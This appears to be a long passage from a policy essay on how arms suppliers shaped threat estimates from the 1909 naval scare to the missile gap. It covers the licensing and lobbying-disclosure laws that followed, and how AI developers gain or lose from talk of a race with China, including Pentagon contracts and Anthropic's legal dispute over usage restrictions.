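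Other contractors had less public ways to influence the estimates. The CIA consulted 40 outside advisers on missiles in 1958–59, some of them from industry. The Arms Control Association points out that governments often hire firms to assess foreign weapons that the same firms could win contracts to counter. Nobody has shown that the CIA's advisers raised the estimates, and the government had few other people to ask.

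### What the alarm changed

Symington and other Democrats mostly heard the Air Force's figures and did not know how strongly the other services disagreed. John F. Kennedy used the missile gap in his 1958 Senate campaign and his presidential campaign, according to the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*. Preble (2004), in *John F. Kennedy and the Missile Gap*, argues that the issue largely won him the presidency. Within months of taking office, Kennedy persuaded Congress to approve two increases in the defence budget, totalling more than 15 per cent.

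The missile gap scare therefore probably affected spending, though a crisis over Berlin also raised it in 1961. The case that contractors caused the scare is much weaker, because the forecast of 500 missiles came before Lanphier intervened and the joint estimates fell afterwards. In its own review, the CIA concluded that its estimates contributed to the crisis but did not cause it, and blamed the surge in Soviet rocketry and public comparisons between the two countries' programmes. An agency reviewing its own mistakes has reasons to reach that conclusion. Still, Sputnik and Khrushchev would have frightened Americans even if Convair had stayed silent.

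According to Reeves in *Missile Gaps and Other Broken Promises*, Kennedy also came to fear that foreign governments would believe his alarming campaign speeches and think the United States was weak. He had Roswell Gilpatric, a senior Pentagon official, give a speech describing how strong the country really was, and edited the text himself line by line.

*Time* reported that Eisenhower privately believed overzealous missile makers were helping to stir up demand for bigger programmes. In his farewell address of January 1961, he warned against "unwarranted influence, whether sought or unsought, by the military-industrial complex". In the passage that the National Archives' *Milestone Documents* reproduces, he also said that the country had been compelled to create a permanent arms industry, but he did not say that the industry had invented the Soviet threat.

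Arms firms can have political influence without seeking it. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that in 1961, 30 of the 50 largest American industrial companies did at least some defence work, and that Congress made sure the contracts reached districts all over the country. A congressman with a missile plant in his district has a reason to believe an alarming estimate of the threat even if no lobbyist contacts him.

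### When a supplier's warning counts for most

In August 1958 President Eisenhower and Symington considered the same claims from the same contractor, and only Symington accepted them. Eisenhower knew that U-2 spy planes had been photographing Soviet territory since 1956, and he remembered the mistaken bomber forecasts. Symington didn't know about the flights or the origin of the forecast, and the missile gap suited both his party and the service he had once run. Eisenhower could not correct him without revealing the U-2.

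Their disagreement suggests that suppliers have the most influence when information about the rival is poor, a military service or political party already wants to believe the warning, and nobody independent can check it. All three conditions were partly met in 1909, when the Admiralty misjudged how fast Germany could build, already wanted a bigger fleet, and faced a Parliament with no other source of intelligence. But at Geneva in 1927 the delegates knew the size of each other's fleets, so Shearer probably mattered less.

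Poor information is not always necessary, since Boeing used its Canton sale to interest Nanking. These cases also come from scandals and investigations, so they may overrepresent firms that were noisy and unusually careless with their letters, and they would miss any company that influenced a decision quietly and left no record.

Independent evidence can narrow disagreements about a threat without ending them. Bird and Bird report that in August 1960 the first fully successful American spy satellite returned more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights had. With more satellite coverage and reports from Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel, the agencies cut their estimate to 10 to 25 launchers within a year or so. The Air Force cut its estimate from about 200 to about 50, but it still forecast 250 for mid-1963, when the other agencies expected 75 to 125.

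## The disclosure, licensing and lobbying rules that followed

Spy satellites let American officials check claims about Soviet missiles, but legislators who worried about arms firms mostly made companies report what they sold, whom they paid or who paid them. Some of these rules came directly from inquiries into the arms trade, but most of the lobbying laws did not.

### The American register of arms makers

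The idea of licensing arms exports predated the Nye Committee. In June 1925, governments meeting at Geneva signed a convention that required each government to license arms exports, allow sales mainly to other governments and publish regular figures for the trade. The convention needed fourteen ratifications to take effect, and it never took effect.

Some American arms interests disliked these features. According to the Nye Committee's *Report of the Special Committee on Investigation of the Munitions Industry* (1936), du Pont's representatives objected to the publicity, and one of the American military delegates told manufacturers that he thought a licensing system was undesirable. In his *Message to the Senate on the Manufacture of Arms and Munitions* (1934), Roosevelt asked senators to ratify the convention and support Nye's inquiry. He blamed the arms race "in no small measure" on the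 makers and sellers of weapons before the committee opened its hearings that September.

The committee then helped to prepare a law. The U.S. State Department's *Cooperation with the Senate Committee Investigating the Munitions Industry*, an official list of documents, begins with a February 1935 letter from Nye to the department's Joseph Green and continues with months of memoranda about legislation on neutrality and the arms traffic. Controlling arms firms was only one of the law's aims. Roosevelt (1935), in *Statement by President Roosevelt, August 31, 1935*, said the new law expressed the country's wish to avoid any action that might involve it in war.

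The inquiry probably explains why Congress acted when it did, but much of the law it passed resembles the 1925 convention. According to the League of Nations' *National Supervision of the Manufacture of and Trade in Arms* (1938), the State Department told the League in November 1937 that American law would now let the country comply with practically all of the convention's terms.

U.S. Congress' *Joint Resolution* (1935), better known as the Neutrality Act, made it illegal to export arms to countries at war once the president had proclaimed that a war existed. It also gave arms makers and traders duties that applied in peacetime:

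- Everyone in the business of making, exporting or importing listed weapons had to register with the Secretary of State, list their products and pay $500 for a five-year certificate.
- They needed a licence to export or import any of these weapons.
- They had to keep records of their foreign trade that the government could inspect.
- Federal agencies could not buy arms from a company that had failed to register.

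Offenders faced a fine of up to $10,000, up to five years in prison, or both.

The act created a National Munitions Control Board of five cabinet secretaries. The Board had to meet only once a year, and the State Department ran the system through a new Office of Arms and Munitions Control. The Board's annual report to Congress had to name every company required to register and give full information about the licences.

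A reader of such a report could have learned that Boeing had a licence to send aircraft to China, but not that its agent hoped a sale to Canton would frighten Nanking into buying more. Publicity might even have helped the agent, because he wanted Nanking to know about Canton's aircraft and an official American list would have been more convincing than his word.

The 1935 law also gave officials little power to stop a sale. They had to issue a licence to any registered company unless the export would break American law or a treaty. They could not refuse one merely because the sale might bring a conflict closer, the danger that Electric Boat's president had seen in arming Peru. The Nye Committee expected the Board to prevent shipments to anyone except recognised governments, but the act's text does not limit licences in that way. The committee also noted that, according to the Secretary of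 State, some companies had not registered.

Congress revised the law in 1937. Garner explains in *The United States Neutrality Act of 1937* that the new resolution made the essential provisions of the temporary 1935 measure permanent. It also cut the registration fee from $500 to $100 for companies that had sold less than $50,000 of arms in the previous year, and those that had already paid the full fee got $400 back.

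The register outlasted the neutrality policy. Congress kept it in the Neutrality Act of 1939, moved it into the general arms export provisions of the Mutual Security Act of 1954, and replaced those provisions with the Arms Export Control Act of 1976, which is still in force. The 1976 act applies to anyone who "engages in the business of manufacturing, exporting, or importing" weapons, the same phrase Congress used in 1935. The present rules are called the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, or ITAR, and by 1937 the State Department was already distributing a pamphlet of laws and regulations on "the International Traffic in Arms".

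Companies that make items on the government's munitions list must still register even if they export nothing. Officials now have much more freedom to refuse a licence, for instance on foreign policy grounds. The law generally favours publishing the countries, types of weapon and quantities involved, but much of the rest of an application stays confidential.

### What Britain did with its Royal Commission

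Britain already licensed arms exports when its Royal Commission reported in 1936, so the argument there was mostly about how strictly the government should control the firms.

The commissioners had weakened their own case for control by rejecting the worst charges against British companies. The government's White Paper of May 1937, which the League of Nations reprinted, quoted them as saying that they were "not persuaded" that British arms firms had fomented war scares, and that the charges were "few and the evidence scanty". They could form no conclusion about foreign firms. The government replied that the proposed remedies carried less weight because the commission had not judged how serious the supposed evils were. Arming All Sides reports that Hankey had given the Cabinet an almost identical text three months earlier.

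The sharpest disagreement concerned export licences. The commissioners wanted officials to ask whether an export was desirable, not just whether anyone objected to it. Ministers refused. They argued that Britain was a small military power in peacetime but might need to become a large one in a war, so it had to let arms firms export to maintain their capacity. They also thought that choosing among customers would cause friction with other countries.

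The commissioners also proposed that the buyer's government issue an import licence for each order and promise not to re-export the weapons. The Spectator thought they had modelled this on the international conventions on dangerous drugs. Ministers replied that Britain already sold war material almost entirely to governments, and that they would not ask for import licences until other supplying countries agreed to do the same.

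Ministers did accept some smaller changes. Exporters of military aircraft, bayonets, swords and lances would need a specific licence instead of relying on a general one. Ministers were also prepared to extend the Foreign Enlistment Act of 1870, which restricted the supply of ships to countries at war, to cover aircraft.

The government agreed with the commissioners that arms firms should earn no more than a reasonable return. The commissioners had not worked out how to ensure this. Ministers said their existing checks on costs, which a Commons committee had recently approved, were working. UK Parliament records show that when the MP Ellis Smith later asked what the government had done about the recommendation, a minister referred him to the relevant paragraph of the White Paper.

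Another proposal would have required officers and former officers to get a minister's approval before working for an arms firm. It would have affected several people involved in the 1909 scare, including Rear-Admiral Bacon, who would have needed permission to take over from Mulliner at Coventry. The government took note of the idea but raised practical difficulties, such as how to define an arms firm and how to punish a former official who had no pension to lose. It promised to study the question for all Crown servants. Requiring approval would have made such moves easier to trace, but it would not necessarily have made officials more sceptical. In 1909 the Admiralty trusted Sir Trevor Dawson even though it knew he worked for Vickers.

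The commissioners' most ambitious proposal was a minister with executive power over arms supply, costs and orders from abroad. The government said such a large change would delay rearmament, but it created a Ministry of Supply in 1939. Arming All Sides presents this as the commission's idea adopted too late, but the approach of war and the need to equip a rapidly growing army are enough to explain the decision. The new ministry also did not take over the navy's supplies.

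Britain also lost interest in a wider treaty. Ministers wrote in the White Paper that reopening the question of arms manufacture and trade would serve no useful purpose unless governments could at least agree to publish their defence spending. In September 1937, the League's Assembly instead asked its members to consider national controls. Canada told the League that it had begun licensing arms exports that July, but had not registered its arms makers, because it had hardly any. Canada assumed that the main powers would act first.

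### The cap on naval profits

The Vinson–Trammell Act of 27 March 1934, which authorised a larger US navy, capped profit at 10 per cent of the price on contracts above $10,000 for naval ships and aircraft. Contractors had to open their books to inspectors, report under oath when they finished the work and pay any excess profit to the Treasury. The Senate did not create the Nye Committee until 12 April, so the committee cannot have caused the cap, although the same public anger about war profits probably helped bring about both.

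A profit cap makes overcharging harder but does much less to discourage firms from spreading alarm. It limits the profit on each contract, not the number of contracts, so a firm that doubled its orders could still double its profit. In the earlier example of a £1 billion order for gun mountings, the makers expected to earn 10 per cent, and this cap would have left their incentive to campaign unchanged.

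### Whether the shipping rule came from the Shearer affair

Two years later Congress required lobbyists for the shipping industry to report their work. Section 807 of the Merchant Marine Act of 1936 applied to shipbuilders and ship operators that held or wanted contracts under the act. Before a representative could argue for or against shipping measures in Congress or before the Maritime Commission, the company had to file a statement giving the subject and the representative's terms of employment and pay. The representative then had to report income and expenses every month.

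Most of the evidence suggests that the rule that made shipbuilders reveal whom they were paying came from Senator Hugo Black's 1935 investigation of electricity and gas companies, although it looks like a response to William Shearer. *Lobbyists*, a history by a long-serving senator (Byrd, 1987), traces the rule to that investigation and never mentions Shearer. Black's witnesses testified that a single congressman had received 816 telegrams that one company's lobbyist had dictated and paid for. Congress responded by adding a registration rule for utility companies' agents to the Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935.

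Black also wanted every lobbyist to register. The Senate and House passed different versions of his bill but could not agree on a final one, so Congress regulated one industry at a time.

Black had his own reasons to distrust the shipping industry, having led a Senate inquiry into the government's ocean mail contracts, which subsidised shipping lines indirectly. Time reported the committee's charges that shipping men had "fattened fabulously on the public purse". The 1936 act replaced those contracts with direct subsidies. It seems more likely that Congress asked who was lobbying because of these subsidies than because of a naval conference nine years earlier.

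There may still be a weak indirect connection. In 1929, the year of the Shearer scandal, the Senate unanimously ordered an investigation of lobbyists in general. Time's *Shearer's Party* described the investigation's main target as the modern lobbyist who earned fat fees by boasting of his influence, a description that fits Shearer well. Black joined the investigating committee in 1930, and Byrd writes that the experience gave him strong opinions about lobbying. But the Senate had already passed a bill to register lobbyists in 1928, before the public learned who had employed Shearer, so the idea of registration did not depend on him.

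The shipping rule would not have covered his most notorious work in any case. At Geneva he gave his figures to reporters and naval experts, not to Congress or a shipping regulator, and the cruiser orders at stake came from the navy.

### Foreign agents and ordinary lobbyists

The Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938 (FARA) also came from an inquiry, in this case into Nazi propaganda. Congress wanted people who spread propaganda for foreign interests to say so publicly. According to the House Judiciary Committee's *Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995* (1995), an agent must register within ten days, identify each foreign client and provide copies of their agreements. Every six months the agent must also report income, spending and meetings with federal officials. As the Congressional Research Service's *Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA)* explains, the law requires disclosure but does not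 ban the propaganda itself.

The Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) covers agents of foreign companies as well as those of foreign governments. Congress shifted its focus more towards commercial lobbying in 1966, after a campaign by foreign sugar companies. A similar French law might have exposed anyone in Paris who helped the Berlin ammunition maker with its false machine-gun story in 1907. But FARA does not cover an American company that warns its own government about a foreign country, unless the company does so for a foreign client.

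Disclosure under FARA has also been patchy. Lawyers in official proceedings and the American subsidiaries of foreign firms can often claim exemptions. The House Judiciary Committee cited a 1990 government audit that found half of the registered agents did not fully disclose their activities.

Congress did not pass a general lobbying law until 1946. Zeller, in *The Federal Regulation of Lobbying Act*, notes that the earlier laws on utilities, shipping and foreign agents had covered only a few of the groups that regularly influenced Washington. The new law grew not out of an arms inquiry but out of a review of how Congress could work more efficiently, in which members heard loud complaints about pressure from lobbyists.

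The 1946 act required paid lobbyists to register and to report every three months who had paid them, where the money went and which bills they supported or opposed. They also had to name any publications in which they had "caused to be published" articles or editorials. This requirement could have exposed planted stories like those a du Pont agent wrote about poison gas under an assumed name, if he had counted as a lobbyist.

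Few people counted as lobbyists under the law. In 1954 the Supreme Court, to avoid striking it down as too vague, narrowed it to paid lobbyists who contacted members of Congress directly about legislation. According to the House Judiciary Committee, people who spent less than half of their time lobbying, or who spoke only to congressional staff, did not have to register. In 1991 government auditors found that almost 10,000 of the 13,500 people and organisations in a directory of Washington representatives had not registered.

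The reports that lobbyists did file were often useless. Some listed $6 cab fares, and one reported $1.31 as a share of a salary. Auditors reviewed more than a thousand reports from 1989 and found that over 95 per cent showed no spending on public relations or advertising. Nobody in the government had authority to check the filings for accuracy, and violations carried only criminal penalties, which prosecutors almost never sought. Byrd writes that by the late 1980s only two lobbyists had been convicted under the act.

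Byrd added a narrower rule in October 1989, as an amendment to a spending bill. The Byrd Amendment prohibits companies from using federal money to lobby for a federal contract, grant or loan. If a company spent its own money, it originally had to name each person it had paid to influence the award and state the amount and purpose. Failing to disclose could bring a civil penalty of $10,000 to $100,000. The rule comes closer than the general lobbying laws to linking a payment to a specific request, but it doesn't cover lobbying for anything other than awards, such as a tariff or lighter regulation.

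Congress replaced the 1946 lobbying law with the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 because it had accepted that the old law did not work. The 1995 act covers contacts with congressional staff and senior executive officials as well as members of Congress. Lobbying firms and organisations with in-house lobbyists must name the clients and issues, estimate their lobbying income or spending, and list the agencies or houses of Congress they contacted. Congress first required these reports twice a year and later made them quarterly.

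The 1995 act also simplified the Byrd Amendment, so companies now mainly have to name the registered lobbyists who contacted officials about an award. Neither rule requires public disclosure of what a lobbyist said in a meeting. The 1995 act does not count speeches and articles for the public as lobbying contacts, and it dropped the requirement to name planted articles, which had been part of the largely ignored 1946 law.

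### Lockheed and payments abroad

Despite the bribery that the Nye Committee had uncovered, Congress did not specifically prohibit American companies from bribing foreign officials until 1977, after another Senate inquiry.

In 1975–76 a subcommittee chaired by Senator Frank Church investigated foreign payments by American companies, including the aircraft maker Lockheed. Lockheed admitted paying at least $22 million to foreign officials and political organisations. In February 1976 the Lockheed executive Carl Kotchian testified about payments in Japan, and that July Japanese prosecutors arrested Kakuei Tanaka, a former prime minister.

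Congress reacted quickly, and in June 1976 it required arms exporters to report political contributions, gifts, fees and commissions connected with their sales. Under Part 130 of ITAR, a company that applies for a licence to sell a foreign military $500,000 or more in weapons or services must tell the State Department about foreign political contributions totalling $5,000 or more. It must also report fees or commissions totalling $100,000 or more, and generally has to identify who received the money. Congressional committees can request the reports, but companies can mark business information in them as confidential, so the public may learn very little.

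The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act followed in December 1977. It prohibits companies from bribing foreign officials to win or keep business, and requires those that sell shares or bonds on American markets to keep accurate accounts. Lockheed was one important cause. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates those markets, had also been tracing secret company funds since the Watergate scandal, and more than 400 companies admitted to questionable payments.

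These rules would have been awkward for Electric Boat in South America because they would have exposed its commissions. But its salesmen could still have frightened customers with talk of a neighbour's fleet without having to report it.

### What the rules reveal

Disclosure can make a warning less persuasive by revealing who paid for it, which may be enough to defeat a campaign that depends on a hidden sponsor. But these rules cover payments, clients, contracts and shipments, and don't require anyone to check whether a claimed threat is real. If Mulliner had filed complete disclosures in 1909, Parliament would have learned that Coventry wanted gun contracts, but not that German yards needed three years to build a dreadnought.

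| Rule | Origin | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Arms traffic convention, 1925 | Diplomacy before the arms inquiries; never took effect | Would have published figures for the arms trade |
| US naval profit cap, 1934 | Naval expansion law, passed just before the Nye Committee began | Contractors' costs and profits, to the government |
| US Neutrality Act, 1935 | Nye Committee and State Department; much of it resembles the 1925 convention | Arms makers, their products and licensed shipments |
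| US Merchant Marine Act, 1936 | Probably Black's inquiries; at most a weak link to Shearer | Shipping lobbyists' subjects, pay and expenses |
| British White Paper, 1937 | Royal Commission, most of whose proposals it set aside | Exports of military aircraft, to licensing officials |
| US Foreign Agents Registration Act, 1938 | Inquiry into Nazi propaganda | Agents' foreign clients, activities and money |
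| British Ministry of Supply, 1939 | Approach of war; the Royal Commission had proposed something similar | No new public disclosure |
| US lobbying act, 1946 | Review of how Congress worked | Lobbyists' funds, bills and planted articles, though few filed fully |
| US duty to report arms-sale payments, 1976 (ITAR Part 130) | Lockheed hearings | Foreign political contributions, fees and commissions, to the government |
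| US Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, 1977 | Lockheed hearings and the wider investigation of company payments | Bribes, mainly through company accounts and prosecutions |
| US Byrd Amendment, 1989 | Amendment to a spending bill | Lobbyists hired to win a particular federal award |
| US Lobbying Disclosure Act, 1995 | Failure of the 1946 act | Clients, issues, spending and the bodies that lobbyists contacted |

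## What AI developers gain and lose from talk of a race with China

The best-known AI developers have signed well-publicised agreements with the Pentagon but, according to public records, have earned very little from them so far. A favourable decision about chips, electricity or copyright could be worth much more.

### What the Pentagon has committed

In July 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI (CDAO, 2025). The total would reach $800 million only if the office exercised all its options (Breaking Defense, 2025). *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports, based on contract papers The Intercept sued to obtain, that the companies agreed to build prototypes for uses from logistics to "warfighting".

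According to HigherGov, a database of federal contracts, the Pentagon legally committed $1,999,998 of that to OpenAI on signing, or 1 per cent. By the end of March 2026, an amendment had given OpenAI another year and raised the recorded value by one dollar, but the total committed was still about $2.0 million.

The other three awards began with the same sum. HigherGov records it for Anthropic, and EnvZone's *Google Public Sector Lands $200M DOD Contract to Develop Frontier AI* (2025) reports it for Google. EnvZone's *AIQ Phase Secures $200M Defense Agreement to Build Next-Gen AI Capabilities* (2025) reports that the fourth award went to AIQ Phase LLC, apparently the company through which xAI signed.

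| Award | Ceiling | Obligated |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI prototypes, June 2025 | $200 million | $2.0 million by March 2026 |
| Anthropic prototypes, July 2025 | $200 million | $2.0 million at signing |
| Google prototypes, July 2025 | $200 million | $2.0 million at signing |
| xAI prototypes (apparently as AIQ Phase), July 2025 | $200 million | $2.0 million at signing |
| OpenAI training for US Cyber Command, October 2025 | $3.5 million | $3.5 million |

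Fortune, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported in December 2026 that OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year in late November. At that rate, OpenAI takes in about $5.7 million an hour, slightly more than the Pentagon had obligated under both agreements in the table. Even if the Pentagon paid the full $200 million in one year, that would add only 0.4 per cent to OpenAI's revenue.

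These records probably omit a good deal of money. Journalist Jack Poulson explains in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* that the Pentagon often buys AI through "other transaction agreements", which fall outside the usual procurement rules and do not appear on the government's main spending website. The Cyber Command contract got almost no attention, though it was worth 75 per cent more than the money obligated under OpenAI's famous "$200 million" award.

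Developers also sell to the military through other contractors. The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* reported that Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, told a court in March 2026 that hundreds of millions of dollars of the company's expected revenue that year came solely from work for the Pentagon. Rao had a reason to choose a high estimate, because he was trying to show that the government had harmed the company. Even $900 million would have been less than 5 per cent of Anthropic's revenue, which an investor put at $19 billion a year that month, according to a Financial Times report that Poulson cites.

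The Pentagon announced another set of agreements in May 2026, this time for using AI on classified networks. The eight companies were SpaceX (which now owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* gives no prices. In July, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) complained that the Pentagon had disclosed almost nothing about the terms except that it could put the technology to any "lawful operational use". She also asked why it had chosen Reflection, which had not yet released a model to the public.

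### The defence specialists

Defence work matters far more to Palantir, which sells data-analysis software, than to OpenAI. Government customers, including civilian agencies and foreign governments, accounted for 55 per cent of Palantir's revenue in 2024, according to its annual report. Its Pentagon contracts are capped at $10 billion, 50 times the cap on OpenAI's prototype award.

Scale AI, which prepares data for training AI models, had received nearly $250 million in Pentagon contracts by early 2025, according to The Diplomat's *US Tech Companies Embrace AI ‘Arms Race’ With China*. That figure may include money the Pentagon had not yet paid, but it is still large for a company much smaller than OpenAI.

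Palantir is also in a more secure position than the companies whose models it uses. Its Maven Smart System, which the military uses to choose targets, ran on Anthropic's Claude until the Pentagon ordered a change of supplier. Palantir kept the work and switched to other models. If a warning about China leads the Pentagon to buy more AI, Palantir can profit whichever developer supplies the model.

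Frontier developers may hope to win a larger share of this market later. *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026) covers 1,743 federal contracts that mentioned AI, dating from September 2023 to March 2026. The contracts could be worth up to $91.8 billion, of which agencies had obligated $7.2 billion. The Defense Department accounted for 98.9 per cent of the potential value.

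The developers' early prices suggest that they were investing in future sales. In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for federal agencies, announced that OpenAI would supply ChatGPT for $1 per agency (GSA, 2025). That same month, Anthropic offered Claude to all three branches of government for $1 (GSA, 2025). About a year later, GSA was renewing some of the expiring offers and had moved ChatGPT to a discounted price based on use.

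### What a favourable rule is worth

The inequality for deciding whether raising alarm is profitable can also be used to compare a contract with a permit. Suppose a developer would earn a 10 per cent profit if the Pentagon spent the full $200 million. A campaign that raised the chance of this by five percentage points would add $1 million to the developer's expected profit.

Now suppose the same developer is waiting for permission to connect a $10 billion data centre to the power grid, and pays 8 per cent a year for its capital. A six-month delay costs it $400 million, so a campaign that raised the chance of avoiding the delay by one percentage point would be worth $4 million. These figures are invented, but developers spend so much on data centres that small changes in policy can be worth more to them than whole defence contracts.

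Faster permits and cheaper power mostly benefit companies that build or rent huge data centres, including Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Meta, Oracle, xAI and OpenAI. Nvidia also gains because it sells many of the chips used in them. President Trump's removal of regulations and his promise of more energy are better examples of what the government itself gave the industry than Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre project announced in January 2025. The Diplomat's article treats Stargate as a sign that race talk was already working, but the $500 billion was planned private investment, not a federal payment, and companies must have been preparing it well before the Chinese company DeepSeek released the model that alarmed Washington that month.

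Preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject, would spare developers from complying with many different sets of rules. Who benefits depends on which laws it overrides. Laws that cover only the most capable models affect a handful of companies, so each would get a large share of the savings and could justify paying to campaign for preemption. Laws about using AI in hiring or lending affect thousands of businesses, which would be more likely to leave the campaigning to a trade association. A big developer that can easily afford to comply might even prefer to keep strict rules that burden its smaller competitors.

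A copyright exception for training AI would save developers licence fees and lawsuits. OpenAI and Anthropic would probably gain more from one than Google or Meta, which already hold enormous amounts of user-uploaded material. Publishers and authors would bear much of the cost, and they have the motive and the knowledge to dispute a developer's claims about China.

### Keeping Chinese competitors out

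Export controls on chips help American developers by making it harder for Chinese laboratories to train and run competing models. They may also leave more chips for American buyers. Anthropic gives up almost no sales by seeking tighter controls, since it already refuses to serve Chinese-owned companies. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for stronger controls after DeepSeek's release, when Anthropic was still a much smaller company.

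Limits on Chinese models would help American developers more directly. Many of these models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Georgetown University researcher Sam Bresnick attributes the Chinese models' popularity mainly to the premium that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google charge for their best models. The delivery company DoorDash, for example, planned to keep its most sensitive work with an American provider and move routine analysis to cheaper Chinese models.

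If the government banned those Chinese models, DoorDash would have to pay an American company for the routine work as well. The three leading developers might not get all of that money, because DoorDash could choose a cheap American open-weight model. A company like Reflection therefore has its own reason to warn about Chinese models, while American companies that use AI but don't sell it have a reason to oppose a ban.

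Security is also a reason to restrict Chinese models, separate from protecting American prices. In *Who Will Make Money on AI?*, Gertz and Kilcrease (2026) recommend that the government assess the security risks and limit Chinese companies' access where those risks justify it. They also want more good American open-weight models. A developer that asked only for the restrictions would be supporting just the part of this advice that raises its own revenue.

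### Nvidia's opposing interest

Nvidia loses sales to the export controls that Anthropic wants tightened, since they stop it from selling advanced chips to China.

Nvidia can also gain from some race talk, because it can sell more chips at home if fear of China persuades the United States to build more data centres. It was one of the eight companies in the Pentagon's classified-network agreements, and it has backed Reflection, which The Wall Street Journal described as planning a Korean data centre to combat China.

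Nvidia can also use the same race narrative to support its request, by arguing that the United States wins by getting as much of the world as possible to depend on American chips, and that export controls push China to develop its own. Gertz and Kilcrease think the government has to balance keeping most advanced computing power in the United States with encouraging other countries to build on American technology. They favour using export controls against China and promoting exports elsewhere, so they agree with only part of this argument.

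Chinese success can hurt Nvidia too. After DeepSeek said it had trained its model with relatively little computing power, Nvidia's shares fell 17 per cent in a day, wiping out nearly $600 billion of market value. Investors apparently feared that developers would need fewer chips. Nvidia therefore has reason to say that China is a serious competitor, but not that a company can compete without buying many of Nvidia's chips.

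### When the government takes the warning seriously

A company that persuades officials that AI will decide the balance of power also gives them a reason to control AI. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an order that lets the government, under a voluntary framework, review powerful new models for up to 30 days before release. Ten days later, the Commerce Department issued an export-control directive that forced Anthropic to take two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline worldwide. The government also asked OpenAI to offer a new system, GPT-5.6, only to vetted partners.

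Anthropic, which had wanted stronger export controls on China's access to chips, lost sales because officials applied export controls to its own products. In March, its revenue had been running at $19 billion a year, or about $52 million a day, so four days without any sales would have cost it more than the $200 million ceiling of its Pentagon award. The actual loss was probably smaller, since customers could use its older models.

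Talk of China was at most part of the reason for these measures. The new framework dealt with cybersecurity risks, which would worry officials even if China had no AI industry. Still, the measures show how expensive government control can be for a developer, and a company that describes its product as a strategic weapon will probably face more of it.

Restrictions can also send customers to Chinese developers. Five Democratic senators warned the White House that foreign customers might adopt Chinese models if officials could suddenly shut off American ones. Bresnick agreed that unpredictable policy made the problem worse, although he thought price mattered more. He added that China was unpredictable too, and that there was talk of Beijing barring foreigners from its most advanced models.

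### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic's hard line on China did not protect it from the most serious clash so far between an American AI developer and its government. Their relationship was good at first, according to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and Anthropic held a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

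In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked to use Claude on GenAI.mil, its AI platform for military staff, and told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but insisted on keeping its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. It said Claude was not reliable enough to run autonomous weapons and existing law did not account for the surveillance AI would make possible. The bans were only contractual, because Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude or block a particular use.

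Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, called the concerns "understandable" at a meeting on 24 February 2026, but said other suppliers had never raised them and would never have a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, a designation that lets the government exclude companies it thinks could spy on or sabotage its systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

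The judge later noted that these threats were hard to reconcile, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated the company as essential to it. A developer that convinces the government that the country cannot manage without its product should expect the second kind of threat.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no defence contractor could do any business with it. OpenAI published an agreement for classified work the next day, and xAI had reached one earlier that week. Anthropic's competitors thus gained from its refusal, but Anthropic won support from many technology workers, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s*. That support may have helped it recruit and sell elsewhere.

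Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, because the government had used two different laws against it. They reached opposite results:

- In late August the California court found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism and had denied it a fair process. It also held that Hegseth's designation under one of the laws was illegal. The judge said the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.
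- On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing national-security work, as Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, reported.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The case was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

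Meanwhile the Pentagon has found other suppliers. Emil Michael, the official in charge of its technology, said in September that it had moved about 90 per cent of its classified work off Anthropic's models and would finish that month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). But the break may not be complete, because the California judge wrote in August that the government was still discussing working with Anthropic on its newer model, Mythos.

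The final cost to Anthropic is unclear. Rao told the court that the government's actions could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", an estimate that accounted for how likely each customer was to interpret the ban as broadly as possible. Poulson thought in March that the dispute had not imposed a financial burden, because the company's annual revenue had risen from $9 billion to $19 billion since the end of 2025. But much of that growth came before the ban, so it is weak evidence of how many sales the ban might later prevent.

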